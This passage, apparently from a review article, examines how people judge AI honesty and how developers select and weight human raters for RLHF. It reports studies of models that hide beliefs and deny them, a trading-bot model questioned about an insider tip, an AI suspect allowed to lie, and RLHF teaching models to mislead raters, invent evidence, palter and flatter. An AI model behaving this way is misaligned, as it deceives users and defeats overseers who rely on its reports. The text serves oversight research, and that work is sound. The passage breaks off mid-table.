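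They then trained 13 models of their own, each of which mentions a hidden belief or behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked. One type believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but says no when asked whether it knows the user's gender. To check that the belief wasn't confined to the training examples, the researchers gave these models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered. Models built on one version of Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on a newer version did so in 78%.

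This method is unavoidably circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers must find evidence of that belief, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The gold items therefore can't include lies that leave no trace.

Software can't yet supply the labels instead. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that examine a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. When the researchers had simply told models to lie, the detectors' median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was 81% to 85%. On the specially trained models, it was 50% to 65%. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that each of eight earlier detectors failed at least one of the paper's checks. Some of those detectors were partly tracking whether the model had followed its instructions.

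### What a rater of AI can use

A person watching a human liar can use the liar's face, voice and story, but these cues reveal little. A written AI answer has no face or voice, and there is no reason to expect a synthetic voice to show the strain that high stakes can cause in a person. However, a rater of AI may have other evidence, some of it much stronger than demeanour.

| Evidence | What it can show | Its main weakness |
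|---|---|---|
| Wording | Evasion, vagueness or contradiction | Training can change a model's style without making it more honest |
| Outside facts | Whether the answer is false | Facts alone can't separate a lie from a mistake |
| Answers to related questions | Whether the model gives a different answer elsewhere | A new prompt may change the belief, and a model may keep up a lie |
| Written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive | A model may leave its real reasons out |
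| Records of actions | Whether a report matches what the system did | They help only with claims about events on record |

Action records are useful in a test that Smith and colleagues describe. A model acting as a trading bot receives an illegal tip, and if it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A rater who saw only the reply would have to judge it by its tone, but a rater with the message log could see that the tip arrived before the trade.

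Reading a model's written reasoning also helps. When Cooney and colleagues gave another AI model both the reasoning and the answers of their specially trained models, it judged them with 82% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because they had removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the model's belief. Smith and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less revealing if future models can plan a deception without writing it down.

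A rater can also ask a model separately how likely its answer is to be correct. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this reported belief from commitment, which is how firmly the model reports that it could defend the answer. When the researchers told a Qwen model to give false answers, its reported belief fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its commitment fell by less. In the most favourable case, a random deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than a random honest one 99% of the time. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, the best figure was 89%. Both figures are far above the 56% typical of human lies, so a follow-up question may help a rater more than careful attention to tone. But it won't always work, because some models trained to answer falsely after a trigger also reported high belief in those false answers.

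### People questioning a deceptive AI

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people can spot a deceptive AI. Visitors to an Italian science festival played detective in a fictional case, such as one about an offensive email. They could ask each of two AI suspects up to four questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both suspects, and the researchers told one to answer truthfully and allowed the other to lie. The player then chose which one to shut off.

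Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. For a choice between two options, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for human lies. The match is partly a coincidence, since players could ask questions and compare two suspects, while Bond and DePaulo's raters usually judged one short statement at a time. But it suggests that the best-known finding of lie-detection research, that accuracy is only slightly above chance, also holds when a rater has only the conversation to go on.

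Extra effort made little difference to accuracy. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Asking both suspects similar questions, as most did, had no clear effect. Players who directly accused a suspect were right less often than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), but the gap could be due to chance.

The deceptive suspect did leave cues. It hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked the detective three times as many questions. A simple statistical model that used these two features along with answer length and the use of ellipses identified the deceptive suspect 75.6% of the time. Always choosing the suspect who used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

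Candussio and colleagues conclude that players ignored the most useful signals. However, the statistical model was trained on hundreds of games with known answers, while players learned whether they were right only after making their choice. The same lack of feedback seems to keep police officers from improving. According to Markowitz and Levine, software that analyses wording can also beat people at detecting human lies, but rarely by enough to make human judgment unnecessary.

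Raters should be wary of learning these cues, because they come from one model playing three fictional roles in Italian, and another model might hedge because it is honestly unsure. Language models can also produce convincing wording when asked. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that when a language model rewrote statements to fool a deception classifier, almost all its changes signalled truth.

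The game also has the ground-truth problem that Smith and colleagues describe. Both suspects were playing characters, and the deceptive one could tell the truth, so the correct choice was the suspect that was allowed to lie, even if it hadn't lied.

### Wording that sways raters

Confident wording can hide errors from raters even when they can look up the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the real error rates.

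| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order to the researchers. In the assertive answers, they reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers found. The researchers knew what they were testing, and their percentages seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the real difference between the styles is uncertain. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors.

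Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' overall impression of an answer can affect their judgment of its factual accuracy. They sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. When a separate group rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals to answer did. Developers therefore can't rely on a general quality score to measure honesty or accuracy.

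Confident wording affects people in several languages, though not equally. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied how models express certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025). In all five, models used phrases such as "I'm 100% sure" for many wrong answers. The researchers measured people's reactions in all but Mandarin, where the models produced too few uncertain phrases for a comparison.

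For each of the other three languages, 45 people who also spoke English saw difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer is how often people relied on strongly confident wording multiplied by how often GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong.

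| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated share of confident replies both relied on and wrong | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, apparently because hedging is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt. Bilingual raters may therefore need separate gold items in each language.

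Most of GPT-4o's confident answers were right, so relying on confident wording is sometimes reasonable. But those answers were only slightly more accurate than its hedged ones, and for the two Llama models in the study the difference wasn't significant. In the lens model's terms, confidence was a weak cue that people used heavily. In *RogueAI*, however, the deceptive suspect's hedging was a useful sign, so raters can't assume that hedging means the same thing in every model.

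People may also prefer lies to which a model is more committed. Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers without revealing the model's reported commitment to each. In 78% of pairs, people said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher reported commitment.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters reward convincing answers, RLHF may teach models to be convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged answers from before and after RLHF without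 knowing which were which.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved more of their answers. The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgments of that task and one based on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Raters whose overall error rate rose |
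|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the rater had written. During training, the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. On the reading task, the trained model became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

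RLHF training also made some readers more likely to label a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence. This fits the earlier prediction that training would make confidence a less reliable guide. The evidence is preliminary, partly because the payment scheme discouraged programmers from admitting that they were unsure.

These results don't show that the models lied, because Wen and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not what the models represented as true. They also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own model. Their model may have learned which arguments raters accept without representing its own answers as false.

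Wen and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues both used models far weaker than today's, but later studies had similar results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On one of the paper's tests, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A model may palter without ever stating anything it internally represents as false, so a rater who looks only for lies would miss the paltering.

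Raters can also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research showing that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and that optimising a model for these preferences sometimes made it less truthful. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.

### Does the speaker matter more than the rater?

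In human lie detection, people differ far more in how honest they seem than raters do in how well they judge honesty. The evidence about AI is consistent with this. Most raters judged less accurately after Wen and colleagues trained the AI model further. When Hosking and colleagues changed only the style instructions, crowdworkers reported a third as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones. But neither team measured how much raters varied in ability, so their results don't show whether differences between raters were smaller than differences in how honest the AI seemed.

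A model's style may affect judgments of honesty even more than a human speaker's does. An ordinary liar has little chance to learn what a particular group of raters finds believable, while RLHF can adjust a model using many thousands of their judgments. The resulting style then appears in answers to millions of users.

The small differences between raters are less certain to carry over to AI, because raters of AI can often investigate an answer instead of relying on weak cues. But being able to investigate may not be enough, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to look things up and still missed most of the errors.

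Few experiments seem to measure both people's judgments of AI honesty and the traits of those people. Candussio and colleagues did not record their players' age or experience with chatbots. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured participants' traits but asked them to judge news headlines and trivia rather than the AI's honesty. Their 1,192 participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from GPT-3 that was misleading about half the time, and could then change their rating.

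When the AI wrongly labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Three traits that might have protected people gave little sign of doing so:

| Trait | Result for false headlines that the AI called true |
|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting first answer) | No significant effect |
| Trust in AI | More trusting people believed bare labels more, but explanations did not significantly widen the gap |
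| Self-rated knowledge of the topic | People who rated their knowledge higher believed the headline more when the AI gave an explanation |

The result for knowledge is weak evidence because Danry and colleagues tested many combinations and people may have misjudged how much they knew. Argument quality had a clearer effect, as people believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support its conclusion. Skill at following an argument might therefore help a rater, although the experiment didn't measure that skill directly.

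To test which rater traits predict accurate judgments of honesty, researchers would need answers from several models whose beliefs they had verified, including honest mistakes as well as lies. If half the false answers were mistakes, a rater who called every false answer a lie would be wrong about half of them, so the test could distinguish raters who were judging honesty from those who were only checking facts.

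Each rater would have to judge many answers. *RogueAI* recorded one verdict per game, which is enough to estimate average accuracy but not to measure any one player's accuracy reliably. If raters' true accuracy averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, each rater would need about 270 judgments before lasting differences between raters accounted for half the variance in their scores. With a standard deviation of 10 points, each would need about 25.

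Researchers should measure expertise and language skill with tests, not self-ratings, and score raters' ability to tell honest answers from dishonest ones separately from their general tendency to suspect dishonesty. They could also randomly assign some raters to see only the AI's answer and others to investigate it using search, follow-up questions, the AI's written reasoning and records of its actions. If expertise predicted accuracy only in the second group, a developer would have little reason to pay for specialists without also giving them the time and access to check answers.

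## Choosing raters by test

A developer can choose raters by having candidates judge gold items, which have known correct answers, and hiring the highest scorers. Selecting by credentials is easier, since it takes only a degree certificate, a job title or a ticked box on an application. But a credential helps only if people who hold it do better on the task, and the developer can find that out only by testing people with and without it.

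One such comparison is *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (November 2026), in which the linguist Carlos Hartmann asked 73 people to each classify uses of "they" in 48 Reddit comments. The word could refer to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "a good driver checks their mirrors") or to one specific person.

| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English | 41 | 68.5% |
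| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Self-declared expertise made no difference, perhaps because the crowdwork platform's category, "English language", didn't clearly mean linguistics. The students' lead suggests that training is a better guide when the researcher knows what it covered. But with only seven students, the gap between them and the self-declared experts wasn't statistically significant (p = .104). The students also worked in a different setting, since Hartmann recruited them locally for a flat fee and they used a spreadsheet instead of an online survey. Two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped with this particular pronoun.

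Hartmann then selected people by performance. Hartmann first removed anyone who scored below chance on four items that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the remaining students and self-declared experts. The 20 people left averaged 78.5% accuracy. They would probably do worse on new comments, because Hartmann selected and scored them on the same answers. On 48 items, someone whose true accuracy is 69% could easily score from 56% to 82% by luck.

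The selection also kept only two of the seven students. One of them scored 95.7%, the best result in the study, and no other student scored above 89.6%, so the five whom Hartmann dropped must have averaged at least 76%. Some of them probably failed the four-item check, which is far too short to identify careless raters reliably. Discarding 23 of the 41 self-declared experts also raised the cost of crowdworkers from about $41 per 100 judgments to $93 per 100 usable ones, compared with $69 for the students.

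Seniority is also an unreliable credential. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, general practitioners with more years of experience were not reliably more accurate at diagnosing written cases. Screening tests can help, at least in face recognition. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that choosing people by their test scores modestly improved groups' accuracy on a realistic task.

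### How long the test must be

A short test may select lucky people instead of skilled ones. Its reliability (the share of the variance in scores that isn't luck) is

reliability = σ² / (σ² + p(1−p)/n)

Here σ is the true spread, p is the average accuracy and n is the number of items. The term p(1−p)/n is the variance that luck adds. Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed for a chosen reliability:

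n = [reliability / (1 − reliability)] × p(1−p) / σ²

Suppose average accuracy is 54% and the true spread is 0.8 percentage points, Bond and DePaulo's estimate for lie detection. Then p(1−p) is 0.2484 and σ² is 0.000064, so a test needs 4 × 0.2484 / 0.000064, or about 15,500 items, to reach a reliability of .8. If the true spread is ten times as large, at 8 points, the test needs a hundredth as many items, or about 155.

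The table also shows how much average accuracy would rise if the developer hired the top-scoring quarter of candidates. If true accuracy follows a normal curve, the gain is about 1.27 × √reliability × σ.

| True spread | Reliability of a 15-item test | Gain from the 15-item test | Items for a reliability of .8 | Gain from the longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | .004 | 0.1 points | 15,500 | 0.9 points |
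| 3 points | .05 | 0.9 points | 1,100 | 3.4 points |
| 8 points | .28 | 5.4 points | 155 | 9.1 points |

A 15-item screen is unreliable even when the true spread is 8 points, but it would still raise average accuracy from 54% to about 59%, which may be worth a few minutes of each candidate's time. At the $2.82 per judgment that Russell and colleagues paid, the 155-item test would cost about $440 per candidate. With a spread of 0.8 points, no test is worth giving, because 15,500 items would cost nearly $44,000 per candidate and improve accuracy by less than a point.

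The first step is therefore to measure how much raters' true accuracy varies on the task itself. For example, a developer could have 50 people judge the same 100 gold items. If they average 54%, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 9.4, the true one is √(9.4² − 5²), or about 8 points. With only 50 people, the real value could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 10, but that is precise enough to show that testing is worthwhile. If the scores vary no more than they would by luck, the developer would do better to spend the money on giving raters more evidence.

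### How AI developers have chosen raters

Developers have often screened raters by testing whether they agree with one another or with experts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists both as standard criteria.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project chose raters mainly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the search for contractors who noticed sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers compared candidates' flags and rankings of answers with their own. They also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt comfortable judging. The 75% cutoff mentioned earlier applied to both flags and rankings, and the cutoff for written replies was 6. The researchers didn't treat these cutoffs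 as strict, and they made the final choice subjectively. A candidate could do well by sharing the researchers' idea of a good answer, without being especially good at catching factual errors.

Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they say they did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of quality, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as good value as a smaller set of carefully checked ratings. But workers who hold sophisticated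 conversations with a model may still miss its mistakes.

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed public documents on six model families from five companies. For Llama 2, Meta tested the people who wrote example answers on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and grading answers. It is unclear whether the people who compared answers took the same tests. Alibaba published nothing about how it hired raters for its Qwen models. Most of the detail comes from the companies' early papers, so current practice may be quite different.

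Some published screening tests for raters are very short. The Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments used ten questions with known answers, along with consistency checks, according to *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019). *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) required crowdworkers to judge whether each of seven sentences contained an error and to get at least six right. Someone who guessed would pass this second test about 6% of the time. Someone who is usually right on 70% of sentences would pass about a third of the time, and someone who is right on 90% would pass about 85% of the time. The test therefore removes most people who aren't trying, but it can't rank the rest.

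Other projects have recruited specialists. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues assembled ten expert panels to build a test of AI models' Russian, including separate panels for programming, science problems, and editing and translation. They selected, trained and examined the panel members instead of relying on credentials alone. In 2026, Afolabi and colleagues had physicians rate medical answers, and Hartmann used students with known training. Recruiting specialists narrows the pool to people likely to know the answers, and an exam can then identify those who do.

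### Selection without right answers

For some tasks a developer has no gold items, perhaps because checking each answer would take an expert several days. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, propose choosing the people whose decisions are most similar to everyone else's. Suppose that two people judge the same yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If they are right with probabilities pᵢ and p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

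S = pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

If a colleague is right 70% of the time, a candidate who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 62% of questions, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. In general, the difference in agreement is the difference in the candidates' accuracy multiplied by (2p − 1), where p is the colleague's accuracy, so the more accurate candidate agrees more often as long as p is above one half. Since nobody knows in advance which colleague is accurate, the method averages each person's agreement with all the others.

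Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four datasets in which the right answers later became known or were easy to look up:

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding from mammograms whom to recall for breast cancer tests | 101 | 155 | .56 |
| Diagnosing skin cancer from images | 40 | 108 | .83 |
| Forecasting political and economic events | 90 | 94 | .84 |
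| Deciding which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | .84 |

Accurate people tended to make similar decisions, while inaccurate people made different mistakes. Selecting people by how much they agreed with others on one set of cases also produced higher accuracy on other cases, and 20 to 30 decisions were usually enough to select them. That is far fewer than the lie-detection figures above would suggest, because people differed substantially in accuracy on all four tasks.

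*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a similar result for people who judged debates between language models. After training these judges, the researchers removed the quarter who agreed least with the consensus, as well as anyone who wrote poor explanations. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

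The method fails when average accuracy is close to chance. At 54%, the multiplier (2p − 1) is only 0.08, so a 20-point difference in accuracy would produce a 1.6-point difference in agreement. Below 50%, the multiplier is negative, so more accurate raters would agree less with the others. Among the linguists who were right about only 38.9% of research abstracts, the one who agreed most with the others would probably have been one of the least accurate.

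A shared bias can also mislead the developer. The formula assumes that each person is equally accurate on both kinds of case, which Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Bond and DePaulo's average rater accepted 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If half the statements are lies, selecting by similarity would favour someone who calls everything true, and so agrees with this rater 57% of the time, over someone who judges every statement correctly, and so agrees only 54% of the time.

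Agreement with other raters also stopped correlating with accuracy on cases that most people got wrong, which is a serious limitation for AI oversight. Most of Wen and colleagues' readers approved wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF, so a reader who caught the errors would have disagreed with the majority and looked like a poor rater. Kurvers and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when a subgroup of raters makes the same mistakes. Many raters who learned from the same faulty guide, for example, would agree with one another and appear accurate. The four datasets showed no sign of this problem, but a developer that trains all its raters together may create it.

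### The costs of testing

Gold items are often easier than the real work. The seven-sentence test in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* used only sentences on which earlier labellers had agreed unanimously. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, raters trained on easy questions before judging hard ones. Items with undisputed answers leave out the cases on which raters are most likely to differ. For example, an easy test would give the same score to two raters who each get 95% of easy items right, even if one could catch 80% of subtle errors and the other only 55%.

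Harder gold items take more work to make. A developer could collect programs that pass obvious tests but fail later in use. Sometimes the right answer becomes known with time, as in the mammogram set, where researchers learned which women had cancer by following their health for up to two years. Gold items also go out of date as models improve and their style changes, so a developer needs a steady supply. Mixing them into ordinary work spreads the testing out over time. If one judgment in ten is a gold item, a rater completes 155 of them in about 1,550 judgments.

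Testing can also make a group of raters less varied, and how much this matters depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne argues that selecting raters who agree with the designers would be self-defeating if their job is to report what the community finds offensive. That job needs a representative group, as does any task in which raters speak for the public. Variety can also help with some factual questions, because people in different situations may notice different harms, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. In Kurvers and colleagues' data, groups of three whose members decided alike did better by majority vote than groups whose members decided differently.

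A strict cutoff has a similar drawback even when every question has a right answer. It raises the average accuracy of the people who remain but leaves fewer judgments to combine. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* points out that it is unclear how many people to keep. In one study it describes, adding people to a group of top performers reduced accuracy, although using several was still better than relying on one.

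Selecting raters by age or origin raises legal as well as practical problems. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, so they asked candidates which topics and groups they felt able to judge. They also selected raters from anonymised data. The resulting group wasn't representative, since about three-quarters of the 19 raters who answered a later survey were under 35.

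Hartmann recruited only women aged 20 to 27, reasoning that young women tend to lead changes in language and are more likely to use "they" for one person. Because nobody else took part, the results can't show whether this restriction helped. Origin can also be a misleading guide. The crowdworkers in that study were native English speakers, but the local students, who had all learned English as a second language, scored at least as well. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic traits did not help predict inconsistent ratings.

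A test measures each applicant's own performance, but it can still exclude more people from one group than another. For example, older applicants might do worse on a test that uses faint recordings. Those lower scores are relevant if the job involves listening, but not if it involves only checking written answers.

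## Weighting raters' judgments

A developer who has tested which raters are more accurate must still decide what to do when several raters disagree about the same answer. The simplest rule is to follow the majority. If five raters are each right 54% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 57.5% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Voting helps little when raters are barely better than chance, and it would take about 110 independent raters at 54% accuracy for the majority to be right 80% of the time.

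### The best weights for independent raters

A majority vote gives the best and worst raters the same say. To find better weights, suppose that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone judges it, and that rater i judges it correctly with probability pᵢ in either case. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "right" from this rater multiplies the odds that the answer is right by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a verdict of "wrong" divides them by the same amount. If the raters are independent, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each rater's vote should have the weight

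wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The side with the larger total weight is more likely to be correct. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. With natural logarithms, a rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and one who is right 10% of the time gets −2.20. The second rater is as useful as the first because the developer can reverse every verdict.

If three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than asking the best rater alone. The majority is right when the best rater and at least one other are right (75.6%), or when the best rater is wrong and both others are right (3.6%). In the weighted vote, the two weaker raters have weights of only 0.41 each and can't outvote the best one, so accuracy is 90%. It would take six raters at 60%, all disagreeing with the best rater, to overrule the best rater.

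| Raters' accuracy | Majority vote | Best weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 58%, 56%, 54%, 52%, 50% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| 55%, 54.5%, 54%, 53.5%, 53% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

The raters in the last row differ about as much as Bond and DePaulo estimated for lie detection. Any three of them outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote always matches the majority vote. In the middle row, the true spread is nearly 3 points, and weighting adds 1.5 points of accuracy.

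Even that small gain assumes that the developer knows each rater's accuracy exactly. Suppose a rater scores 70% on 50 gold items, in a group that averages 54% with a true spread of 3 points. The reliability formula from the previous section gives about .15, so the best estimate of the rater's accuracy is only 15% of the way from 54% to 70%, or about 56.5%. A true accuracy of 70% would justify a weight of 0.85, but this rater's weight should be 0.26, because most of the rater's lead over the group average is probably luck.

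### Estimating error rates without right answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates raters' error rates and the true answers together, without using items whose correct answers are already known. It needs several raters per item, and raters must share enough items to be compared. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to comparisons of AI answers, where raters choose "A is better", "B is better" or "tie".

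The method gives each rater a table of probabilities instead of a single accuracy. The entry C(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives verdict k when the true answer is t. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Give each item a provisional probability for every possible true answer, such as the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and use them to fill in each rater's table. If an item is 80% likely to have the true answer "A is better", the rater's verdict on it counts as 0.8 of an example of how they respond to such items. The average of the probabilities over all items also gives an estimate of how common each true answer is.
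3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities. For each item, the probability of true answer t is proportional to how common t is, multiplied by C(t, k) for the verdict k that each rater gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed verdicts at least as probable as the round before did, but the calculation can settle on a solution that isn't the best overall.

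The tables allow the method to correct for a rater's bias toward one verdict as well as their inaccuracy. A suspicious rater might call 95% of wrong answers wrong but also call half of the right answers wrong. If half of the answers are right, this rater's overall accuracy is 72.5%, and a single weight would shift the odds in favor of either verdict by a factor of 2.6. With the table, a verdict of "wrong" shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, while a verdict of "right" shifts them by 0.50/0.05, or 10, so the method gives this rater's approval more weight than their complaints.

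Huang and colleagues ran the method on MultiPref, the dataset of expert and crowdworker judgments described earlier. They scored each of the 227 raters on the chance of giving the matching verdict, averaged across the three possible true answers. The mean was .65, and most raters fell between .5 and .8. Someone who ignored the material being judged would score .33. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few items, so they are weak evidence of those people's ability. Because MultiPref has no independent right answers, a high score means only that a rater's verdicts fit the answers the method inferred, which is a form of agreement with other raters.

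### Reliability inside a reward model

Reward models can build in differences between raters more directly. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose the better answer more often when it is much better than the alternative. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The standard version uses the same β for every rater, but *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) sets out versions in which β differs between raters. A rater with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with an infinite β always picks the answer with the higher score, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. When one answer scores a point higher than the other, a rater with a β of 1 prefers it 73% of the time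 and a rater with a β of 3 prefers it 95% of the time. When the gap is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 65%. A fixed error rate would not reflect this difference between easy and hard comparisons.

The best weight for a rater's vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the rater picks the better answer. Under the formula, this weight equals β times the gap between the answers' scores, so on the same pair of answers, a rater with a β of 2 should count four times as much as one with a β of 0.5.

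*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows how to compare raters' β values from their choices. If a rater picks the worse of two answers with probability P, ln(1/P − 1) gives β multiplied by the gap between the answers' scores. If two raters pick the worse answer 10% and 40% of the time on the same pair, the results are 2.20 and 0.41, so the first rater's β is about 5.4 times the second's. Choices alone don't determine the absolute values, because doubling every β and halving every gap would leave the predicted choices unchanged. A developer can fix the scale and then estimate the scores and all the β values together from the full set of comparisons.

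*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a single β still assumes a rater is equally reliable on everything. A doctor may deserve a high β for questions about drugs and a low one for questions about contracts. Liu and colleagues allow for this by giving each rater a separate β for each topic. They tested this on the PRISM dataset, sorting raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. The estimated β values helped to decide which group to ask and affected how much each reply counted in fitting the reward model. However, the experiment compared ways of choosing raters and questions, so it doesn't show how much the weighting itself helped. When questions were picked at random, using the β values to help choose raters gave mixed results. In one setting, the resulting reward model's selected answers had an average human rating of 69.3 out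 of 100, compared with 68.7 when raters were also chosen at random. In another setting, the figures were 69.1 and 69.3.

Raters also use rating scales differently, which is a separate problem from accuracy. One person's 60 may be another's 80. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates how far each rater's scores sit above or below those of others and how much the rater stretches the scale, then pulls these estimates towards the average, more strongly the more uncertain they are. With 1,394 PRISM raters, this reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6% compared with applying the same correction to everyone, or by 7.0% without the pull towards the average. The reward model still picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs, as before, because moving or stretching a scale doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

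### Gains in RLHF

Two recent projects tested whether weighting raters by reliability produces better language models. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater an estimated probability of being correct and updates it during training. It weights each judgment by combining this probability with the language model's current estimate of which answer is better. Huang and colleagues use the Dawid and Skene method to decide which answer won each comparison, then give the most weight in training to comparisons where reliable raters agree.

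Both teams trained small language models on MultiPref and compared them with models trained on equally weighted judgments. The table shows the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI rater compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are adjusted so that a model doesn't gain by writing longer answers.

| Study | Language model | Equal weights | Weighted by reliability |
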